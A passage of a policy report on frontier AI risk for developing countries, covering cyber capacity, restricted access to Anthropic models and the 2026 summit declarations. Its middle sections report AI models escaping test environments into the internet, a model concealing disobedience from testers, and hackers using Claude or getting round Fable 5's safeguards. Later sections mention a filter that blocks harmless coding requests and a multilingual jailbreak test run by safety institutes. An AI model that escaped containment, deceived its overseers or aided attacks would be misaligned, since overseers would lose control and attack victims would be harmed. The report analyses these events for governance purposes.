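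The damage also depends on how quickly somebody notices an attack and contains it. *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, says that 77% of the emerging and developing economies with the highest financial-sector risks have weak cybersecurity capacity, compared with 12% of high-income countries. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 77% covers only the riskiest developing economies while the 12% seems to cover all high-income countries, but the gap is too large for this difference to explain all of it.

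Banks in these economies have capital to absorb losses, with a median capital ratio of 18.2% across 1,415 banks in 2024, but capital can't restart a payment system. Tronco (2026), in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*, reports a survey of 25 central banks in which 92% said that offline ways to pay were unavailable or limited. An outage would do less harm where people still mostly use cash, so it may hurt Kenya, where mobile money is heavily used, more than some poorer countries.

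### Counting the responders

Three days before the Bridgetown summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, Global Issues reports. These teams take reports of cyberattacks, warn other organisations and help victims recover. Gill cited the *World Development Report 2026*, in which the World Bank counted something slightly different.

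A 2024 World Bank note says that high-income countries host more than 500 incident response teams, and that only six low-income countries have a team in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the leading international association in the field. These figures are not directly comparable because the first is a number of teams and the second is a number of countries. Any of those six countries could have more than one team, and other low-income countries could have teams that never joined the forum. The figures are also at least two years old.

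The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so the corrected share with a team in the forum is roughly a quarter, which is less dramatic but still low. Biometric Update cites a similar estimate from World Bank experts that only 20% of low-income countries have a fully functional response team.

However, low-income countries make up less than a fifth of the Group of 77. Neither figure covers India, Indonesia, Kenya or Nigeria, because all four are middle-income countries.

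### What attackers have already done

The clearest case of an AI-assisted attack on a government outside the rich world is from Mexico, where hackers used Anthropic's model Claude in a series of attacks on government agencies in December 2025. The World Bank reports that they stole 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, civil registry files, officials' logins and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the last figure cannot be a count of individual victims. Mexico is not in the Group of 77, but its government agencies are probably more like those of Brazil, which is a member, than those of Britain.

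The World Bank also cites a finding by Amazon's researchers in early 2026 that hackers had used easily obtained AI tools to get through 600 firewalls in dozens of countries. With that many countries involved, some of the victims were very likely in the Group of 77. The hackers didn't need an unusually powerful model, which suggests that weak security mattered at least as much as AI.

Costa Rica suffered a much worse attack in 2022, when ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until somebody pays, forced the government to declare a national emergency and cost the economy a substantial amount. The attack happened months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so although it shows how badly a cyberattack can hurt a small country, it doesn't show how much AI adds to the risk.

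None of these cases shows how well the attackers would have done without AI. They might have stolen the Mexican data anyway, only more slowly. Even so, attackers have already used AI against countries that build no frontier models.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before criminals got a similar tool. The named launch partners in this effort, *Project Glasswing*, were all American and included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

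About 50 organisations had access at first. Anthropic says they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when it expanded the programme. The expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats the Financial Times's list of 14 of these countries, of which India is the only developing one.

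This head start also had some benefit for everyone else. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, users in Ghana can install the same patch as users in the United States, and Anthropic said that most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure to many other countries. But 10,000 serious flaws require many patches, and a ministry with two technicians may fall further behind in installing them. The partners also would have had little reason to check a tax system that a local contractor had built for one African government.

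India's response seems to be the best documented of any developing country's. Within about two weeks of the announcement, officials at the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, were discussing the risks with the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, according to The Star's *India's central bank in talks with global regulators* (2026). The body that runs India's main retail payment systems tried to get early access to the model for itself and a few banks. Tech Observer explains that Indian regulators could not easily assess the model themselves, so they depended on information from foreign counterparts closer to Anthropic.

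Regulation Asia's *Reserve Bank of India* reports that by 1 May India had barred its banks from using Mythos while it negotiated with the United States for fair access. The two positions can be consistent, because a regulator may reasonably want to test such a tool before letting banks run it on live systems. India also requires payment companies to keep transaction data on servers in the country, and using a foreign model could make that harder.

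In June the central bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, said India had still not received access to Mythos, to his knowledge. Infinity Compliance's *RBI says it is fully prepared for Anthropic’s frontier AI model Mythos* quotes him as saying "we are fully prepared to deal with Mythos", and adds that the central bank had sent security advice to the institutions it regulates. A bank's preparedness for Mythos is difficult to judge when its regulator has never tested the model.

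Smaller countries would have found all this harder than India, which is one of Anthropic's largest markets and can call the Federal Reserve. In Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*, Tuhu Nugraha, an Indonesian analyst, argues that risks from frontier AI may spread worldwide while early warnings and access for testing stay with a few companies and governments, so other countries must prepare "with less information and less time".

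The argument against wider access is that each additional organisation with the model would have been another place from which somebody could steal or misuse it. Anthropic required partners to meet its security standards, which a weak cyber agency might fail even though it needs the help most. Advance notice of which patches are urgent would be safer to share than the model, and probably more useful to a small team.

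### The June withdrawal, seen from abroad

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 worldwide and released Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

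The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if it was right, foreign defenders lost a useful tool while attackers could switch to another model.

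The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans and Indians, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. If it had been able to check, Americans could have kept access while only foreigners lost it, and a future order could easily work that way.

Access returned less equally. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Foreign users had no say in those terms. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that customers in general got no notice when the controls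 began or ended.

The order probably did little immediate harm abroad. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few hospitals or banks can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The order mattered more as a precedent. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says it was the first time a government had caused general access to a model to be suspended, and suggests that other countries now have a strong reason to build their own models or find less restrictive suppliers.

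That debate had already begun in India, Anthropic's second-largest market. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals for a $5 billion fund and calls to use open-source models. Outlook Business reports that others, including Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani and N. Chandrasekaran of the Tata group, thought India should concentrate on applications instead. An Indian frontier model would be expensive and might lag behind the best American ones. A cheaper precaution is to design important services so that they can switch models, and to keep a downloaded open model in reserve. The US government cannot turn off a downloaded model, though such a model may have weaker safeguards.

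Since then the US government has taken a larger part in deciding who gets the most capable models. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was choosing which companies and organisations could use them (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that it approves companies' releases. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) says it was still unclear in October whether the administration's unpublished framework for frontier models prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A cyber agency in Nairobi or Jakarta therefore can't know whether it will have any access to the next model like Mythos.

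### What has happened, and what tests and arguments suggest

Cyberattack is the only frontier risk with documented effects that very probably include developing countries. The evidence for the others is of different kinds.

| Risk | Best evidence | Effects in developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Data theft in Mexico and 600 breached firewalls | Very likely |
| Models that break out of human control | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | None documented in that case |
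| Models that deceive the people testing them | Mythos concealed disobedience during Anthropic's tests | Rests on tests |
| Help with biological weapons | Tests of what models know and can explain | Rests on tests and argument |
| Permanent loss of human control | Forecasts and reasoning about future systems | Rests on argument |

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a model can escape from a test and damage someone else's systems. The model used a previously unknown flaw to get onto the internet, according to Spencer Fane. Programmers around the world, including in developing countries, download models from Hugging Face, so a worse break-in could have spread to them, though this is a guess.

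The World Bank reports that Mythos Preview also escaped its test environment and reached the internet. Tests like this can reveal a danger before anybody gets hurt. They are weaker evidence about particular countries such as Malawi or Bolivia, because they do not show whether anyone would use the model there or whether local defences would hold.

The main reasons for developing countries to worry about biological weapons are that a contagious disease would cross borders and that a country with too few nurses would struggle to treat the sick. Both points seem right, but they concern how bad an attack would be and are little help in judging how likely one is.

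### Would basic security help more?

A finance minister might accept all of this and still prefer to fund a cybersecurity response team rather than a frontier AI policy. The minister cannot decide who gets access to Mythos, but can make the tax office install security patches. Tested backups help a hospital recover from ransomware whether or not the attackers used AI. The hackers who breached 600 firewalls did so with ordinary tools, which is a good reason to start with these basic defenses.

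Between 2014 and 2024, the World Bank supported 64 countries in building basic cyber defences, often by setting up response teams (World Bank 2025). In Ghana it helped to create a national team and a cyber authority, and people have used their contact point for reporting cybercrime more than 50,000 times. That shows Ghanaians wanted such a service, but not how many crimes the authority solved or prevented. The World Bank (2026) now also recommends arranging emergency funding and response procedures before an attack, so that officials don't have to negotiate a budget while the payment system is down.

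For cyberattacks, this reply is mostly convincing. A country that cannot install ordinary patches would gain little from testing frontier models, and it keeps most of the benefit of improving its own defences. The reply's main weakness is that some flaws are known only to attackers and have no patch yet. Countries need early warning of these, which increasingly comes from American companies and agencies with access to the best models. In July the White House launched a clearinghouse with companies to deal with flaws that AI finds. For most countries, getting early warnings from it to their response teams may matter more than being able to use the models themselves.

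AI could also make up for some of the shortage of experts. A technician in Lilongwe could ask a model to check a server's settings or explain a suspicious file. But safeguards can block some of this work. Anthropic says the filter it added to Fable 5 in June blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. When that happens, a small ministry may have no specialists of its own to ask, as a large bank would.

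Basic security protects much less against biological weapons or models that escape human control. Defending against those requires disease surveillance, rules for laboratories and some influence over the companies that build the models. But a developing country could reasonably start with cyber defence and add the rest later, since a response team would also give it people who can understand a warning about a new model and know whom to call. Nugraha wants developing countries to pool such warnings across banking, energy, telecommunications and public administration. A country without a response team would have little to contribute and nobody to act on the warnings it received.

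## Whether different priorities obstruct international coordination

The clearest refusals to sign texts on frontier AI risk since February 2025 came from the United States, once alongside Britain and once alongside Paraguay. The United States objected to regulation and to the UN's role. If developing countries' priorities obstructed cooperation on frontier risk, some of their governments should have refused to sign and complained that the texts neglected bias, misinformation or access, and they had several chances to do so. Governments that don't sign a statement seldom explain why, so silence is harder to interpret.

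### The Paris refusal

The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 put the public interest and access first. Britain and the United States, the two governments that had done most to promote frontier safety, refused to sign it and gave different reasons. A British government spokesperson said the text did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance or sufficiently address harder questions about national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a young industry, and that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

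Britain's reason for not signing is the best evidence that different priorities can obstruct an agreement. India co-chaired the summit with France, and the resulting text contained too little about national security to satisfy Britain. But Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa signed it, and so did Canada, Germany and Japan, which presumably had worries similar to Britain's. A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains even less about frontier risk, so it had no settled rule against signing texts about access.

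Vance objected to regulation in general, so a longer passage on biological weapons would probably not have won American support.

### A vote on forty scientists

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 without a vote. Its 40 members assess research on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the secretary-general's list of members. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

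Most American allies voted for the panel, as did China and Russia. The vote did not divide rich countries from poor ones, or governments worried about frontier risk from those worried about bias. Another 72 member states did not vote, but this may mean little, since a small mission in New York cannot send someone to every meeting.

The panel's breadth probably helped, because a government could support it whether it feared deepfakes or pandemics. Its first report covers seven areas, including security, the economy, human rights and child safety, according to Tanner and colleagues. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, also declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Different priorities are more likely to prevent agreement when governments have to act on evidence than when they only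 have to collect it.

### The Call for Control

A harder test came on 21 September 2026, when Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, published a short statement about the most capable models. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The leaders who signed it made three demands:

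1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators should get enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
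3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds.

The statement mentions neither bias nor misinformation. Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission initially signed it.

| Group | Countries at launch | Number |
|---|---|---|
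| EU members | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain | 8 |
| Other rich countries outside the Group of 77 | Australia, Canada, Iceland, Norway | 4 |
| Group of 77, high-income | Bahrain, Singapore, UAE | 3 |
| Group of 77, other | Kenya, South Africa | 2 |
| Others | Kazakhstan, Moldova, Türkiye | 3 |

Five developing countries signed, making up a quarter of the signatories, a smaller share than at Bletchley. None was among the least developed. India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh, the six most populous developing countries apart from China, did not sign. The five that did have about 140 million people, less than 3% of the population of developing countries excluding China.

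Global Issues reports that the total had risen to 32 states by 20 November. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, gave that figure without naming the 12 new signatories, which may include some of the large countries that had not signed earlier. But even if all 12 were developing countries, only about one in eight members of the Group of 77 would have signed.

Many countries that worry about frontier risk were missing too, so these numbers support the popular claim less than they seem to. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the main absentees on the second day. Britain is unlikely to have stayed out for lack of interest, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

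The way the organisers recruited signatories may explain some of the absences. In *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), Støre recalls texting Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson describe the push as the work of a club of Western presidents and prime ministers. A government outside that club might have seen the statement only when everyone else did. This explanation weakens with time, since the statement stayed open for others to join.

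Some governments may also accept that the danger is real but dislike the proposed remedy. The third demand could lead to an international body with verification powers, but the Group of 77 had asked in Geneva for full respect for sovereignty. India's guidelines list loss of control as a risk but advise against a new domestic AI law. A government with that view could easily hesitate to support a new global institution.

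Kenya and South Africa are the most informative signatories. South Africa's delegate in Geneva had talked about bias, misinformation and cybersecurity, and Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, wanted a definition of safety that included bias and environmental damage. Both presidents then signed a text that mentions none of these concerns except security. They evidently thought their countries could care about present harms and still join an agreement on frontier risk.

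### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a more detailed text, the Paris Call on AI safety and security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) sets out three commitments. Governments, researchers and developers would build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Everyone involved would accept responsibility according to their role. They would also share information about serious incidents and set up early warning systems.

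Developers promised to disclose known risks and to keep the means to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Policymakers recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Clear liability rules could matter a great deal to countries that host no AI companies, because their citizens would otherwise have to sue in California or Beijing.

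The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list, with six states, of which Bahrain was the only developing country. The Dutch government's list the next day added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. allAfrica reports that Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders by the Bridgetown summit. Britain, France and Japan, which were among the governments missing from the Call for Control in September, had therefore joined a similar text by mid-November. Neither early list included the United States, China, India, Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

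Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, signed even though the text offered it no money. For its government, the most useful parts are probably the public repository of test results and the promise to make evaluations "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". Either would save a ministry the cost of testing a model itself. One signature is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that poor countries will discuss frontier risk only in return for finance.

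The Paris Call offers less to countries with weak institutions, because signatories commit to strict compliance with standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, and many developing countries have no such authority. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Call lacks effective enforcement. Macron seems to have had this problem in mind when he told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles to gain access to markets. That would strengthen the Call if governments with large markets were willing to exclude companies that refused.

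### Bridgetown

The summit in Barbados on 23 November put frontier risk and access on the same agenda. More than 250 people attended, including officials, company representatives, researchers and staff of AI safety institutes, according to the Chinese-language report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). The organisers left out military uses of AI and devoted a roundtable to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. They planned no negotiated outcome, so governments had no joint text to refuse. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected Chinese experts.

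António Guterres used the summit to ask governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would contain:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put the rest into practice

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that Guterres wanted member states to develop the framework within a year. Gill had already said that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety infrastructure. A voluntary framework is easier to agree on, but it would give Barbados no new legal power over a company in San Francisco.

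The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the "Global South". Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They proposed giving every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems.

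Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. This argument is more persuasive than the general appeal to fairness in many summit speeches. A regional pool of chips could let a university in Bridgetown test an openly released model or train a small system to translate Caribbean creoles. The pool would be far too small to train a frontier model, so sharing it would add little danger.

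The proposals cover both oversight and computing power but don't make either conditional on the other. Nobody promised chips to countries that adopt safety rules, or threatened to withhold them from countries that don't. According to Telecompaper, Finland's transport and communications ministry said the main message was that AI should be human-centred and well governed, with its benefits shared more evenly. That could satisfy supporters of either agenda, perhaps because they agree or perhaps only because it is vague.

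### A switch for small states

Mottley's most specific demand was for the power to cut off a model. Answering questions at the summit, she agreed that Barbados needed a "kill switch" for emergencies and said she wanted it to be "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a developer should have to pay if its AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank.

This seems feasible for services that a government buys. A contract could let the finance ministry suspend an AI agent at once, keep its records and switch to another supplier. The ministry would need a backup for the agent's work, because a hospital that relied on a model for prescriptions could be harmed if the model were suspended, not only if it kept running.

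If an agent running on servers in Virginia attacked a bank in Bridgetown, blocking the developer's product in Barbados would not stop the attack. Someone who controls those servers would have to do that. The shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call would help, but they leave control with the developer. Small states would need a reliable way to reach the company and some assurance that it would act on their requests.

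A right to switch a model off would also not have helped foreign users in June, when an American order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from everyone. Those users needed assurance that the service would continue. A small country would find it much harder to get that assurance in a contract than a right to switch a model off, because the developer has to obey its own government.

### Kenya and the network of testers

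The international network of AI testing bodies is the best place to see whether countries with different priorities can work together, because its members run tests as well as issue statements. Ten governments and institutions founded it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the title.

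Thigo said in February 2026 that Kenya was the only member from the Global South, according to Digital Watch. Singapore also belongs to the Group of 77, so by that measure there are two. Either count is a small share of the membership, and India, which had announced its own institute a year earlier, had apparently still not joined. However, Thigo did not think the divide was simply between rich and poor countries, and said that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies."

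Kenya joined without a dedicated safety institute, which suggests that a country can take part without its own version of the British body. It needs people with time for the work, and a language or some expertise that the other participants lack.

Both were useful in the network's second joint test, whose early results came out around the time of the Paris summit. Singapore led it, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain taking part. The design was as follows:

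1. The testers chose two openly released models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2.
2. They picked ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.
3. They translated prompts that tried to get harmful answers, more than 6,000 in all. These covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.
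4. A language model judged each answer, and human speakers of the language reviewed the answers too.

The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The automated judge and the human reviewers sometimes disagreed, so a developer that relies on a model to grade safety in Kiswahili may get the wrong result. The testers also found that prompts need to be adapted to the local context as well as translated. A prompt about fraud, for instance, needs to describe a fraud that local people would recognise.

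Both models are now old, and the percentages matter less than the method. Weak safeguards matter to both agendas, but the test's five categories did not include bias, and nobody studied how the models were used in a clinic or a welfare office, so the test would not have satisfied Orembo. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks, which again threaten rich and poor countries alike.

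The network has little power over developers. The Paris Call gives it a role in making test methods and results available to more countries, so governments could benefit without joining. Safety networks could also duplicate each other's work. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, whose centre helped found the Global South network of researchers, warned at its launch that other safety networks were starting in Africa, in China and through the UN. He wanted them to coordinate rather than compete, and to concentrate on problems that need work across borders.

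### What explains the weak coordination

Governments have issued many statements since 2023 but have set no binding international limits on frontier models. Disagreement over which risks matter may be one reason, but it does not appear to be the main one, because governments that agree about frontier risk have also found it hard to act together. Britain, France and Japan did not sign the Call for Control when it appeared, and the United States, which tests models at home for hacking and weapons risks, has resisted giving the UN a role.

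Disagreement over priorities affects the wording of international texts. Britain declined to sign the 2025 Paris statement at least partly because of its emphasis, and American diplomats at the UN have objected to references to disinformation that many developing countries want included. In that dispute, the American refusal to discuss one of these countries' priorities is as much an obstacle as any refusal of theirs to discuss frontier risk.

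Rivalry between the United States and China is a better explanation for the lack of limits. Each government has reason to fear that slowing its own companies would help the other. Støre said he heard the American president saying that "the only thing that matters is beating China in the competition." Participants in a Brookings dialogue in July doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open models. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN's efforts to link existing initiatives cannot impose binding constraints on either country.

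Rivalry does not fully explain the obstacles to coordination. China signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement, and voted for the scientific panel. Countries have also been able to discuss safety without first choosing a side. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined the American-led alliance on chips and minerals in June and signed the Call for Control in September. Some governments may still be wary of annoying the United States, which decides who gets access to American models. Many members of the alliance wanted reassurance about that access, according to Tanner and colleagues.

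American opposition to global governance is the explanation that best fits the refusals. The United States objected to regulation in Paris and to the UN's authority in the vote on the panel. But it still takes part in some forums. Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke at the Global Dialogue about adoption and economic growth, although Aneja and Gupta called the United States absent. The United States also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which is entirely voluntary. This pattern suggests that the US government will discuss AI almost anywhere but resists commitments that might constrain its companies or strengthen the UN.

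That opposition matters because most of the leading developers are American. Eighteen governments can agree on how to evaluate frontier models, but few of those models are developed in their countries. They can partly work around the US government by dealing directly with the companies, as France did when OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call. But a company's promise is easier to withdraw than a law, and Google and Meta were not on the first lists of signatories.

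Lack of capacity explains the absences. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Delegations came from 163 countries, so about two-thirds were newcomers. An official who handles AI along with telecoms, data protection and the post office may have no time to study a statement from Oslo, let alone get a president to approve it. The country's absence from the list of signatories would then look like indifference.

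American opposition and rivalry with China therefore seem to explain most of the failure to agree on limits, and a lack of capacity seems to explain much of the developing countries' absence. Different priorities seem to explain less, but they may account for some of the silence, since a minister who thinks frontier risk is somebody else's problem has little reason to say so. The strongest evidence for this is the absence of large developing countries from the Call for Control, and an explanation from India, Brazil or Indonesia would be more useful than another count of signatures.

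### Safety in exchange for access

Countries with different priorities could make a deal in which rich countries help pay for computing power and training, and developing countries support oversight of frontier models. The three texts of autumn 2026 go some way towards such a deal. The table lists their proposals. For Bridgetown, it combines the Call to Action, Guterres's framework and the proposals that news reports attribute to participants.

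| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Bridgetown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation of frontier models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown by developers | – | Yes | – |
| Help for all regions to evaluate models | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Shared computing power | – | – | Yes |
| New money | – | – | Urged, with no sum |

The best precedent for such a trade is probably the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first because the substitutes were expensive. In 1990 governments agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and both countries soon joined the treaty. The money did not weaken the treaty, because it paid for what the treaty required, which was to stop using the chemicals.

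Developing countries had leverage in that case, because if China and India had filled their homes with cheap refrigerators that used the old chemicals, they could have undone much of what everyone else achieved. Most have no frontier models to give up, but they can offer rich countries votes at the UN, reports of incidents, enforcement against criminals, and speakers of languages in which safeguards fail. They could also offer their markets if they adopted Macron's idea of admitting only companies that accept the Paris principles. These are worth something, but perhaps not the billions that an ambitious programme on access would cost.

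Rich countries may also be slow to deliver what they promise. In 2009 they promised developing countries $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and did not reach that sum until 2022. A government that accepted safety rules now in return for chips later would risk a similar delay.

The trade could also fail in the other direction. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it also needed to spread faster, especially in developing countries. Both statements may be true, but Microsoft sells the technology. If "access" comes to mean discounted subscriptions, a country could end up with more AI and no better means of checking it. A text that promises both safety and access also lets each government carry out only the part it likes. In New Delhi, neither side got much, because governments endorsed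 access without committing money to it and endorsed security without naming any particular danger.

The two aims are less likely to dilute each other when the same money pays for both. A trained tester in Accra gives Ghana more control over what its hospitals buy, and can also tell the rest of the world when an AI safeguard fails in Twi. Computing power is less certain to serve both aims, because the managers of a shared pool might give all of it to start-ups. Governments could reserve part of each regional pool for evaluation and ask those who use that part to publish their results.

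Countries could start with modest steps that don't need American or Chinese permission. Chatham House favours a Costa Rican suggestion for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which would mean shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and test methods that work in several languages. It also recommends that groups of interested countries pool computing power, and cites Brazil's AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners.

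Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, when the framework will have barely begun, and a successor with other interests could let the proposal lapse. The Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate to convene after that. Britain's G20 presidency and the Swiss summit will still give governments other places to pursue the proposal.

Different priorities will matter even in technical work. The Paris Call advocates timely reporting of "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other warning signs of serious harm. An agent that breaks out of a test environment plainly qualifies. It is doubtful whether this would cover a translation error that kills a patient in Tigray or a welfare system that wrongly cuts off a thousand families. Officials have to agree on what counts as a serious incident before they can share reports of one, and different priorities could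 slow agreement on this more than they have slowed the signing of statements.
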